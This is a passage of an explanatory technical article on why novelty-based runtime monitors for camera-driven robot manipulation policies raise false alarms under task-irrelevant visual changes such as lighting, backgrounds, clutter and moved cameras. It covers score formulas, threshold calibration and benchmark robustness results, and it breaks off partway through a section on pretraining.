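# False alarms from task-irrelevant visual change in robot manipulation policies

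## What counts as a false alarm when a robot sees something unfamiliar?

Robots that handle objects by camera often run alongside a monitor, a program that stops the robot or calls for help when an attempt seems to be going wrong. A false alarm is an alarm in an attempt that succeeds without help, or would have. A new object in the background can be enough to cause one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate, then placed new objects, such as pieces of fruit or a pan, in the background. Across this and two similar tasks, the arm still completed 85 of 152 attempts. On the bowl task, two monitors that score how far the current observation is from the training data raised an alarm in 57% and 73% of the successful attempts. If those monitors had controlled the arm, they would have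 stopped it during attempts that it was going to complete.

### How the robot learns and what the monitor does

A policy is the program that controls such an arm. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often a written instruction, and outputs motions. Researchers train it by imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. A person performs the task many times, usually by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records what the cameras showed and which movement followed. A neural network then learns to produce the recorded movement from the recorded observation. Römer and colleagues used 100 demonstrations for each of their three tasks. Their policy predicts a chunk of 30 actions, and the arm executes the first 15 before the policy predicts again from fresh images. A rollout is one whole attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or the time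 limit.

This procedure does not label which parts of the image matter for the task. If every demonstration took place on the same bare table, the recordings don't determine what the network will do when there is an apple on it.

Pretraining makes the policy more likely to cope. A generalist policy has learned from a large collection of tasks, scenes or robots before anyone adapts it to a particular job. Many generalist policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take a network already trained on images and text and add a part that generates robot actions. The policy in the bowl experiment, SmolVLA, is a small VLA with 550 million parameters. The pretraining data for such a policy may have included plenty of fruit even if its hundred bowl demonstrations contained none.

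At each planning step, a runtime monitor computes a score, compares it with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is too high. A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, scores how far the current observation is from the training data. An action-based monitor scores the motions that the policy proposes. The system's designers decide what happens after an alarm. In *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the robot pauses itself once the score has stayed above the threshold for several planning steps in a row. An expert then takes over, either a person or, in one experiment, an AI agent.

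Researchers usually set the threshold using a handful of successful rollouts in familiar conditions, a step called calibration. For each real-world task, Römer and colleagues took ten such rollouts, recorded the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. This keeps false alarms rare as long as conditions stay the same. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for its own monitor, this type of calibration keeps the chance of a false alarm below a preset level. The proof covers only successful runs drawn from the same conditions as the calibration runs, so it no longer applies if, for example, someone rearranges the table.

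### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

Novelty detection rests on the assumption that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, took that assumption apart for image classifiers. They separate the set of familiar inputs from what they call the model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model is correct. The two sets overlap without coinciding. Carried over to robots, this gives four combinations, and even a perfect novelty detector gets two of them wrong:

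| | Rollout succeeds | Rollout fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar observation** | No alarm, correctly | No alarm: a missed failure |
| **Unfamiliar observation** | Alarm: a false alarm | Alarm: a caught failure |

False alarms from task-irrelevant visual change belong in the lower left cell. Guérin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labelled 93.7% of its ordinary test photographs correctly, and still labelled 80.4% correctly when they doubled the brightness. A detector that rejected every brightened photograph would discard about four correct labels for each wrong one. More accurate novelty detection would not help, because the brightened photographs really are unfamiliar.

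Novelty detectors can also miss failures in familiar scenes. Römer and colleagues tested a policy on Push-T, a simulated task in which it pushes a T-shaped block into place, using scenes that matched the training conditions. The policy still failed in 80% of its attempts. One of the two novelty detectors from the bowl experiment caught 15% of those failures, which is unsurprising because the scenes contained nothing new to detect.

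Many robot runs with visual or other changes fall in the left column of the table. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran a VLA through 1,400 simulated rollouts with altered lighting, backgrounds, cameras, object layouts, instructions, image noise or robot starting positions. It succeeded in 751 of them, so an alarm in every run would have been wrong more often than right. Römer and colleagues conclude that, for modern generalist policies, a shift in the observations is "not, by itself, a reliable indicator of impending failure".

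The rows of the table are also less clearly defined than they look. Guérin and colleagues point out that there is no agreed line between familiar and unfamiliar. For example, it is unclear how much extra brightness makes a photograph new. The space of images is so large that only the training examples themselves are indisputably familiar. The columns are easier to define, since anyone can check whether the bowl ended up on the plate. That is a good practical reason to judge a monitor by how rollouts end rather than by how well it detects novelty.

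### Measuring a monitor

In most studies, the monitor's task is to detect failed rollouts. The catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which it raises one. Many papers instead report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, so a true negative rate of 0.43 means that 57% of successful rollouts set off an alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the true negative rate. It is 50% for a monitor that always raises an alarm or one that never does.

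Suppose a robot makes twelve attempts with fruit on the table. Eight succeed, with the monitor's score peaking at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Four fail, with peaks at 5, 10, 11 and 12. The threshold, calibrated on the bare table, is 5.5.

- The monitor catches three of the four failures, a catch rate of 75%.
- It also flags four of the eight successes, a false-alarm rate of 50%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.
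- Of its seven alarms four are false, or 57%. This share depends on how often the robot fails, so it is a different number from the false-alarm rate.

Another common measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the failure has the higher score in 28 of the 32 possible pairs of one failure and one success, which gives 0.875. The AUROC is this high even though the monitor interrupts half of the successful runs. Raising the threshold to 9.5 would remove every false alarm and still catch the same failures, but runs on the bare table could not have shown this. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high when a change of scene raises all of them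 and causes false alarms at the old threshold.

Detection time is how long a failed rollout runs before the first alarm. Agia and colleagues report it in seconds. Römer and colleagues report it as a fraction of the task's longest rollout, so an alarm at step 100 scores about 0.2 if the longest rollout has 500 steps. Detection time means little alone, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has a perfect score. Römer and colleagues therefore rank detection times only among monitors that catch at least 40% of failures and flag at most 60% of successes.

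False-alarm rates from two studies are comparable only if both count alarms the same way. Usually, a rollout counts as flagged if the detector's score crosses the threshold at any step. Zhu and colleagues built a failure predictor that updates its risk estimate after every action. By the 60th action, the estimate had crossed the threshold at least once in 50.7% of successful rollouts, but it was above the threshold at the 60th action itself in only 12.5%. In one successful rollout that raised an alarm, under changed lighting, the robot paused briefly while grasping, then secured the object and finished the task 43 actions later.

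### Irrelevant to the task, harmless to the policy

A visual change is irrelevant to the task if it leaves the goal, the objects to be handled and the physical motions that would succeed unchanged. Irrelevance can be judged from the scene alone, but whether the change is harmless depends on the particular policy. Guérin and colleagues include this dependence in their definition by tying scope to a specific model, so a network with different weights will probably have a different scope.

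A moved camera is the clearest example of a change that leaves the task the same but can still make a policy fail. The bowl and the plate have not moved, and the same arm motion would still work. But every object now appears in a different part of the image, so a policy that has learned to link image positions with motions may reach for the wrong spot. For the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that perturbs tabletop tasks, Zhang and colleagues list success rates of 0.8% for the VLA OpenVLA, 15.8% for another VLA, π0, and 61.7% for a version of π0 that they trained with their own method. With the camera in its usual place, the two versions of π0 succeeded about equally often, at 94.2% and 94.3%. An alarm at every moved camera would therefore be right almost every time for OpenVLA but wrong in about six out of ten runs for the retrained π0, although the scenes are of the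 same kind. A novelty detector that compares observations only with past observations cannot tell these cases apart. Agia and colleagues describe such monitors as not "policy aware".

Extra objects are harder to classify. An apple at the edge of the table is irrelevant to the task, but an apple between the gripper and the bowl is relevant because the arm needs another path. A policy can also mistake an extra object for the target. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark of visual robustness, included physical trials with a distractor in the target's usual place and the target somewhere else. Both policies tested succeeded far less often, apparently because they relied on the familiar layout instead of looking for the target again. This change is relevant to the task, since the target has moved, but the result still shows why "just a distractor" is a poor description of what a policy has to deal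 with.

The idea that a monitor should respond only to harmful changes predates the current generation of policies. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) proposed detectors that are sensitive only to changes that affect performance. In their example, a drone's policy is unaffected by colour and lighting, so a denser field of obstacles should set off its detector but new paint or lamps should not. They count a new set of environments as out of distribution only if the policy's expected performance there is worse than in training.

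### What the label "success" leaves out

All of these rates depend on sorting rollouts into successes and failures, and the sorting is crude. Agia and colleagues label a rollout only by whether the robot completed the task in time. In one of their simulated tasks, two robots must close the three lids of a box within 24 seconds, and they note that a policy can do this while damaging the lids. They removed successes with unacceptable behaviour from the calibration data by hand, but labelled the test runs by completion alone. An alarm raised just as a gripper crushed a lid would therefore count as false if the lids then closed in time. The same applies to near misses, so an operator would probably have wanted some of the alarms counted as false.

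The time limit distorts the count in the other direction. Zhu and colleagues end each rollout after 220 actions, so a robot that needed 230 counts as a failure. An alarm during that rollout then counts as correct, even though the robot would have succeeded with ten more actions.

False alarms are harder to measure on a robot in service, because nobody can observe how a halted run would have ended. Agia and colleagues avoid this problem by recording complete rollouts and applying the monitors to the recordings afterwards, so every alarm has a known outcome. If a person finishes the job after an alarm stops the robot, the bowl reaches the plate either way, and nobody can tell from the log whether the robot needed help. To measure false alarms in service, an operator would have to let some flagged runs continue and accept the risk that they will fail.

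## Why do novelty detectors react to light, background and clutter?

In most novelty detectors, a neural network, often part of the policy, first turns the camera images and joint positions into an embedding, a list of numbers that can have thousands of entries. The detector then computes a single score from that list. The four scores common in robotics all measure how unusual the embedding is, and none includes a term for whether the robot will complete the task.

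### How the scores work

The simplest score is the nearest-neighbour distance. Write e for the current embedding and e₁, e₂ and so on for the embeddings from the training data. The score is the distance from e to the closest of them:

score(e) = minᵢ ‖e − eᵢ‖

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a condensed version. It compresses the training embeddings, groups them into 64 clusters and measures the distance from the current embedding to the nearest cluster centre.

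A Mahalanobis distance starts from the average training embedding, μ, and takes into account how much the training embeddings varied in each direction. The covariance matrix C holds that information, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation numerically stable:

score(e) = (e − μ)ᵀ (C + λI)⁻¹ (e − μ)

If the numbers in the embedding vary independently, this score divides each number's squared deviation from its average by its variance plus λ, then adds up the results. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) applies the score to the last layer of a VLA.

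Random network distillation needs two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor network f learns to reproduce the target's output on familiar embeddings, and the score is the error that remains:

score(e) = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖

The target's output has no meaning in itself. The predictor is trained to match it only on familiar embeddings, so nothing forces the two networks to agree on others, and the error there is usually larger. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where it was meant to react to anything new so that a program would explore. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the policy's own embeddings and calls the score RND-OE, where OE stands for "observation embedding".

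Xu and colleagues introduced the fourth score, logpZO. It uses flow matching, a technique that many policies also use to generate actions. During training, the computer takes a familiar embedding e and a list of random noise z of the same length, and mixes them in a random proportion u to get e + u(z − e). A network v learns to output the direction from the embedding to the noise, z − e. At run time, the network takes one step from the current embedding towards noise, and the score is the squared length of the result:

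ẑ = e + v(e, 0), score(e) = ‖ẑ‖²

A familiar embedding should end up among ordinary noise values, close to zero. An unfamiliar one tends to end up far away.

Success affects these formulas only through the choice of training data, which are demonstrations or rollouts that went well. Because the data include no failures, they cannot be used to distinguish dangerous deviations from harmless ones. Xu and colleagues explain that they treat a failure as something outside the training data because those data are all successes.

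Novelty scores can still track failure when the novelty is relevant to the task. In the 2025 experiments of Römer and colleagues, the average RND-OE score was higher in runs that failed under familiar conditions than in runs that succeeded under changed ones, as a failure monitor requires. But most of the changes were to the sizes of blocks, the shape of a pushed object and the positions of targets. Unlike new lighting, these all alter the motion the robot has to make.

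### A brighter lamp and a displaced bowl

An invented embedding with two numbers illustrates the problem. One is the offset between the gripper and a bowl, in centimetres, and the other is the brightness of the scene. In the demonstrations, the offset ranges from 0 to 20, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The lamp was always the same, so brightness stays between 98 and 102, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 1. The correct motion is to close the offset, whatever the brightness.

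| Scene | Offset | Brightness | Correct motion | Nearest-neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | 100 | 10 cm towards the bowl | about 0 | 0 |
| Brighter lamp | 10 | 110 | 10 cm towards the bowl | about 8 | 100 |
| Bowl pushed away | 25 | 100 | 25 cm towards the bowl | about 5 | 9 |

The brighter lamp gets the highest score in both columns, although the correct motion has not changed. The displaced bowl, which requires a longer reach than any in the demonstrations, gets a much lower Mahalanobis distance. The logpZO score would behave similarly. If the training embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution and the flow model carries an embedding all the way to noise, the squared length of that noise equals the Mahalanobis distance. If the flow model takes only a single step, the score also depends on how the network behaves away from its training data.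 Random network distillation depends on this behavior too, and no simple formula gives its score for the lamp. Its predictor never trained on a brightness of 110, so a large error there is likely but not certain.

Most of these false alarms come from demonstrations that varied too little. The Mahalanobis distance divides the lamp's squared deviation, 100, by the variance of brightness in training, which is 1. If the demonstrators had varied the lighting so that brightness had a standard deviation of 10, the same lamp would score 1 and the displaced bowl would still score 9. If brightness had not varied at all, the divisor would be λ alone, and with λ = 0.01 the lamp would score 10,000. The distance therefore gives the most weight to directions that hardly varied in training. In a dataset from one table in one room, lighting and background hardly vary, while the positions of the gripper and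 the bowl vary in every demonstration.

Real embeddings make the imbalance worse because they are long. In one of Xu and colleagues' real-robot tasks, an observation has 6,732 numbers. If these varied independently and a new lamp shifted each by half a standard deviation, no single number would look odd. But the Mahalanobis distance adds up all 6,732 small contributions, and the total would rise by more than 14 times its normal fluctuation. A slipping bowl affects a small part of the image and probably far fewer of the numbers. In practice many of the numbers move together, which weakens the effect, but a change across the whole image still tends to raise the distance more than a change in one corner.

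### Which embedding the detector uses

One remedy is to compute the novelty score from an embedding that the lamp doesn't affect. Raw images are the worst choice, since a lamp changes nearly every pixel. Features from a general vision network should be less sensitive to brightness, but they describe the whole picture, so a pan in the background can affect them as much as the bowl does.

The policy's own layers look more promising because they were trained for choosing actions. Römer and colleagues give this as a reason for using the policy's encoder in RND-OE, arguing that unusual values there should be more indicative of failure than unusual raw observations. How much irrelevant detail an encoder drops depends on the policy and the layer. In the bowl experiment, Römer and colleagues took the embedding from the middle layer of SmolVLA's vision-language model, which stores numbers for every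 part of its input, including every patch of the camera images. A pan at the edge of the table changes the numbers for the patches it covers, and neither detector is designed to give those patches less weight than the bowl's.

Even using features from the last layer before the action does not solve the problem. Seligmann and colleagues point out that these features accumulate values from the whole network, some of which the final step learns to discard. The final step multiplies the features by a matrix, so if there are 1,000 features and an action has seven numbers, the features can change in at least 993 independent directions without changing the action. A Mahalanobis distance on those features still counts changes in all of these directions.

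Seligmann and colleagues compared three scores on the same last-layer features across six real-robot tasks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a detector catches more failures with fewer false alarms. For a VLA called X-VLA, the averages were 0.91 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.92 for random network distillation and 0.90 for logpZO. For π0.5, a successor to π0, they were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.76. Changing the features had a larger effect. Random network distillation fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when the features also carried the random noise that π0.5 uses to generate actions. These results suggest that a better distance formula is unlikely to fix the problem, but they don't show which layer works best when the lighting changes. Testing that would require keeping the score fixed, changing only the lighting, and comparing the embeddings from each layer.

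### The same problem in image classifiers

Image-classification researchers had documented a similar weakness by 2024. Detectors in that field are usually meant to detect objects of a class that the classifier never learned. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) asked whether detectors respond to new classes or just to a new style of image. They collected 31,807 photographs from 637 new classes, choosing photographs that resembled the training photographs in every other way. They compared the detectors' scores for these photographs with the scores for images of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches.

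A good detector of new classes should give a photograph of a new class a higher novelty score than a sketch of a familiar class. Across randomly chosen pairs, and averaged over 13 networks, the nearest-neighbour score did so only 26% of the time and the Mahalanobis distance 31%, while guessing would give 50%. The simplest method tested, which uses the classifier's confidence in its answer, reached 46%.

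A sketch may differ more from a photograph than one photograph does from another, so Yang and colleagues ran a test on another collection of restyled images, using a separate network to match images by their similarity to the training set. Three newer detectors still reacted more strongly to style than to new classes. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%. Two of the detectors had ranked the original photograph as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class images, but they ranked the zoomed version as more familiar than only about 61% of them.

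They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should not rate any image as more familiar than another. Yet they rated blurred images as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the reaction to style must therefore come from basic image statistics rather than from what a network learns about its task. These results come from convolutional classifiers and single photographs, so the percentages do not carry over to robots, but the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores follow the same principle in both fields.

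### What calibration guarantees

A high score causes a false alarm only if it crosses the threshold. Engineers can set the threshold with a form of conformal prediction, which provably limits the false-alarm rate. They take the highest score from each of M successful calibration rollouts, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and use the one at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the false-alarm rate they will accept. With 20 rollouts and a δ of 10%, the threshold is the 19th score.

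The proof doesn't assume any particular distribution of scores. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its maximum score is equally likely to land in any of the 21 positions below, between and above the 20 old values. Two of those positions are above the 19th value, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. The plain 90th percentile that Römer and colleagues used in the bowl experiment, with ten calibration rollouts, lies at or just above the ninth value, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 2 in 11, or 18%.

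Small calibration sets can also push the threshold too high. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 rollouts and a target of 5%, for which the rule above selects the highest value. They warn that one unusual calibration run can then raise the threshold so far that a detector misses most failures. The guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers only successful runs, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

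The guarantee no longer holds when the lamp changes. Suppose that calibration under the old lamp put the Mahalanobis threshold at 12. Under a brighter lamp, brightness varies between 108 and 112, so the brightness term alone is between 64 and 144. Every rollout now crosses the threshold at its first step, whether it is going to succeed or fail, and the false-alarm rate is 100% instead of 10%. More calibration under the old lamp would not help, because it would only make the threshold more precise for that lamp.

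Recalibrating under the new lamp would bring the false alarms back down, but it would not fully fix the score. The distance is squared, so a flicker from 110 to 111 adds 21 to it, while a flicker from 100 to 101 under the old lamp added 1. Moving the bowl from an offset of 10 to 25 adds 9 under either lamp, so under the new lamp the detector would have trouble distinguishing the displaced bowl from ordinary flicker at any threshold.

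Xu and colleagues ran into the calibration problem on real robots. In one task, a two-armed robot picks up a fallen cup and wipes up the spill. The towels in the training data were all white or grey, but the test used a green one. One of their two policies still succeeded in 76% of 50 attempts and the other in 52%. In another task, the robot had to fold a crumpled towel that lay next to an unfamiliar blue spatula. When the thresholds were set using only familiar scenes, most of the detectors got worse, and at times they flagged nearly every successful rollout.

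Xu and colleagues suggest an explanation other than a simple shift in the scores. Many of the successful runs under the changed conditions were slow or jerky, and they think some of these perhaps should count as failures. This is plausible, since a score computed from camera images and joint positions would respond to slow or jerky motion as well as to a green towel, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

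Some visual changes have little effect on how well a threshold works. In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised the camera by 10 cm partway through each rollout, and thresholds from undisturbed runs still worked well. They also found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. This is a limitation in a failure detector, but it may also have made the scores less sensitive to the camera's movement.

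### Why one high score is enough

A monitor that raises an alarm as soon as the score crosses the threshold in effect classifies each rollout by its maximum score. A passing shadow or a reflection on a pan can therefore trigger an alarm in an otherwise normal-looking run. Calibrating the threshold on maximum scores accounts for spikes that occur in familiar scenes, but not for spikes caused by objects that were absent during calibration.

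A small increase in the chance of a false alarm at each step can greatly increase the chance of at least one during a rollout. If a rollout has 30 planning steps and the steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 10% per rollout corresponds to about 0.35% per step. If new clutter makes a false alarm ten times as likely at each step, the rate per step is still only 3.5%, but 66% of successful rollouts will contain at least one. Consecutive scores in a real rollout tend to be similar, so the real increase would be smaller.

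Some monitors vary the threshold over the course of the rollout because scores are often lowest at the start. If done carefully, this keeps the guarantee on the false alarm rate. Xu and colleagues calculate the average score at each step from some of the calibration rollouts, then use the largest deviations in the others to set how far the threshold is above that average. Calibrating each step separately is simpler but loses the guarantee. If 1% of successful runs exceed the threshold at any given step, 26% will exceed it at least once in 30 independent steps.

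In 2025 experiments with step-by-step thresholds, Römer and colleagues found that detectors which judged each step separately flagged most successful rollouts. Adding up the scores over a sliding window of recent steps greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly. A window helps with brief spikes, such as a reflection, but not with lasting changes, such as a new lamp. If ordinary steps score about 2 and a reflection scores 12 for one step, the total over ten steps rises from 20 to 30. A lamp that adds 100 to every step raises the total from 20 to 1,020, so the false alarm remains.

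## How well do policies cope with new lighting, backgrounds, objects and camera positions?

The number of false alarms depends partly on how often policies succeed under visual changes. In simulation, OpenVLA, a policy from 2024, succeeded less than 10% of the time when the lighting changed. The best policies of 2026 succeed more than 95% of the time in the same test. They do nearly as well with new backgrounds, but still fail much more often when the camera has been moved. Results from tests on physical robots are more mixed.

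### The benchmark behind most of the numbers

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, generated 14,000 variants of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Each variant changes one of seven dimensions: lighting, background textures, object layout, camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, or image noise such as blur and fog. They removed variants that all or most of the policies they tried had solved, which left 10,030. A policy usually trains on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and then attempts each variant once. Its score is the share it completes.

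Fei and colleagues published one set of success rates from before this selection and another from the final benchmark. Later papers copy from both, so π0's success rate with a moved camera appears as 15.8% in some and 13.8% in others. The table below uses the final benchmark's rates for the three oldest policies. The other rates come from *E0.5* (Lai, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). All are percentages, and "unchanged" means the ordinary LIBERO tasks.

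| Policy | Unchanged | Lighting | Background | Layout | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2024) | 76.5 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 (2024) | 94.2 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 68.9 | 13.8 | 6.0 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 74.2 | 56.4 | 31.9 | Fei and colleagues |
| π0.5 (2025) | 96.9 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 84.5 | 78.4 | 73.6 | Lai and colleagues |
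| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 79.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | Ma and colleagues |
| FastWAM (2026) | 97.6 | 82.0 | 55.5 | 66.5 | 16.0 | 46.3 | Lai and colleagues |
| MCF-Proto (2026) | 97.7 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 82.1 | 69.7 | 66.0 | Yang, Zhao and colleagues |
| E0.5 (October 2026) | 98.9 | 98.5 | 95.5 | 85.6 | 84.4 | 83.7 | Lai and colleagues |

Newer policies are mostly more robust, but FastWAM is an exception. It completes 97.6% of the ordinary tasks, more than π0.5 does, but only 55.5% with new backgrounds and 16.0% with a moved camera. A high score in familiar scenes is therefore weak evidence that a policy will do well in changed ones.

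Ma and colleagues also published the counts behind their rates. ABot-M0 completed 1,084 of the 1,142 variants with changed lighting, so a detector that raised an alarm at every lighting change would have produced 1,084 false alarms and 58 correct ones. Raising an alarm every time the camera was moved would have produced 1,050 false alarms and 549 correct ones.

### Lighting and backgrounds

The lighting variants change the colour and direction of the light, the strength of reflections, or whether objects cast shadows. The background variants put new textures on the walls, the floor or the tabletop.

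OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT start from the same pretrained network, so pretraining can't explain the jump from 8.1% to 88.7% under new lighting. The two differ in their fine-tuning, which is further training on the test tasks. OpenVLA generates each action as a series of coarse steps, while OpenVLA-OFT outputs a chunk of precise actions at once. OpenVLA-OFT also has a second camera on the robot's wrist. A version that Fei and colleagues tested without the wrist camera still reached 76.8% under new lighting and 93.6% with new backgrounds. Most of the gain therefore came from the fine-tuning, and the extra camera added about 12 points under new lighting.

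They think the wrist camera helps because a new light mainly alters the wide view from the external camera, while the close-up view stays fairly stable. They replaced the external camera's images with black frames to check how much the policies relied on each view. Three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks using the wrist camera alone. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

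LIBERO-Plus trains and tests policies in the same simulator. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, instead took policies that had been fine-tuned on recordings of real robots and tested them in a more realistic simulator. On two simple tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, they report 90–100% success across changes in the colour and brightness of the light and in the shadows. Their detailed results show that this range fits only π0.5:

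| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light colour | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Shadows | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Overexposure | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| New background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| New table texture | 87.5% | 60% | 22.5% |
| External camera moved | 85% | 45% | 50% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60% | 25% | 10% |

π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that encodes actions differently. Yang, Dagli and colleagues also say that new textures cost less than five percentage points, but they don't list success rates for the unchanged scene next to these results. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of π0's poor showing is due to the changes. It completed only 5.0% of the tasks in the full 120-task benchmark, so it may simply be bad at these tasks. π0.5 managed 28.0% there. Being robust to lighting on an easy task is compatible with failing most harder tasks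 in any light.

*HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a physical robot with a printed nature scene around the workspace, which replaced the laboratory background in every camera view. The policy was π0.5, fine-tuned to work alongside a person. In one task, the robot cleared cans off a table while the person sorted other rubbish, and it succeeded in 65% of attempts both with and without the backdrop. In the other, it put a bread roll in the container the person pointed to, and it succeeded in 65% of attempts with the backdrop and 70% without. These results are encouraging, but with 20 attempts per condition, a real drop of 20 points could have gone unnoticed. The table also stayed the same, so the area right around the objects looked familiar.

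A change closer to the task reduced success more. When the person wore clothes in colours absent from the demonstrations, average success across six tasks fell from 75.8% to 65.0%, even though Song and colleagues had deliberately varied clothing colours during training. Most of the extra failures were ordinary handling errors, such as slipped grasps, rather than collisions with the person.

The strongest real-robot evidence against π0.5's robustness comes from *ΔWAM* (2026), which introduces a competing policy of the same name. In one task, a robot with dexterous hands moved ingredients in the order given by an instruction. π0.5's average progress score was 0.73 under standard conditions, 0.53 under red light, and 0.10 under green light or with a new tabletop background. The ΔWAM policy scored between 0.60 and 0.73 in all four conditions. In a whiteboard-wiping task, however, its score fell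 from 0.80 to 0.20 with the new background. Each score averages only three attempts, so the exact values mean little, but a fall from 0.73 to 0.10 is hard to dismiss. The new background lay directly behind the objects the robot had to handle, unlike the nature scene in the HABIT experiment.

Even in simulation, new textures are a mild test of how well a policy copes with a new setting. Lai and colleagues also ran the policies on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark designed to expose memorised solutions. The same copy of E0.5 completed 95.5% of the LIBERO-Plus background variants and 53.8% of the tasks in LIBERO-PRO's changed environments. For π0.5, the figures were 94.1% and 52.4%.

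### Added objects and moved targets

The "layout" category of LIBERO-Plus mixes two kinds of change. Some variants add objects from a collection of 416 that the policy has not seen. Others move or turn the object the robot must handle. Only the added objects can count as task-irrelevant change.

Fei and colleagues tested added objects and moved targets separately. For five of the ten policies, including π0, added objects lowered success only slightly, while moved targets lowered it a great deal. The layout rates in the table therefore probably understate how well these policies cope with clutter. UniVLA, a policy from 2025, completed 81.0% of the variants with new backgrounds but only 31.9% of the layout variants. Added objects did it little harm, so moved targets must account for most of its layout failures.

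Clutter was a bigger problem in the RoboLab tests. For most policies, success fell as Yang, Dagli and colleagues put more objects on the table, although π0.5 still completed some tasks in very crowded scenes. One difference is that these policies had to find the target from a written instruction in a scene they had never trained in. In LIBERO-Plus, adding objects leaves the target where it was in the demonstrations, so a policy can succeed by reaching for the usual place. More objects also give a policy more chances to pick the wrong one.

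### Moved cameras

In the camera variants, LIBERO-Plus moves the external camera up to twice as far away, swings it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turns it by 2 to 10 degrees. The wrist camera is unchanged, so a policy still has one familiar view, and policies seem to depend on it heavily. Without its wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in these variants fell from 56.4% to 10.4%.

In the RoboLab results in the table above, all three policies did worse with a displaced wrist camera than with a displaced external camera, and π0.5 dropped to 60%. Yang, Dagli and colleagues also estimated which camera positions were most likely in successful runs. These clustered tightly around the original position for the wrist camera but were more spread out for the external camera. A knock to the wrist camera therefore often does predict failure.

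Progress on moved cameras has been uneven. E0.5 reaches 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, but on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark of two-armed tasks with the same seven dimensions, the best result *ΔWAM* lists is 45.6%, from π0.5. The ΔWAM policy falls from 92.2% in the original scenes to 19.1% with moved cameras, even though it keeps more than 91% under new lighting, backgrounds and layouts.

Changes to the robot's starting pose have been about as hard for most policies. They also require the arm to make a different motion, so these failures are not evidence about task-irrelevant change. They still matter for monitoring, because an unusual pose also looks unfamiliar. In RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, π0.5 completes 27.6% of these variants, while ΔWAM completes 81.4%.

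Training can remove much of the weakness. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful simulated runs with varied lighting, backgrounds, added objects, camera positions, instructions and noise. Its success with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, though the test camera angles differed from those in training by only 5 degrees, so the viewpoints were not truly new. Its success with new starting poses, which the extra data did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The experiment shows that a policy becomes robust to the kinds of change it has trained on, but that this robustness carries over only weakly to other kinds.

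### Are large pretrained policies the robust ones?

Römer and colleagues tied their conclusion about unfamiliar observations to modern generalist policies, which suggests that pretraining on large robot datasets is what makes a policy robust. There is good evidence that it helps. Lai and colleagues trained a range of policies on RoboTwin, a two-armed simulation benchmark, using only clean scenes. They then tested them in scenes with random backgrounds, lighting and clutter. Leaving out E0.5, success in the random scenes rose with the amount of robot data used in pretraining:

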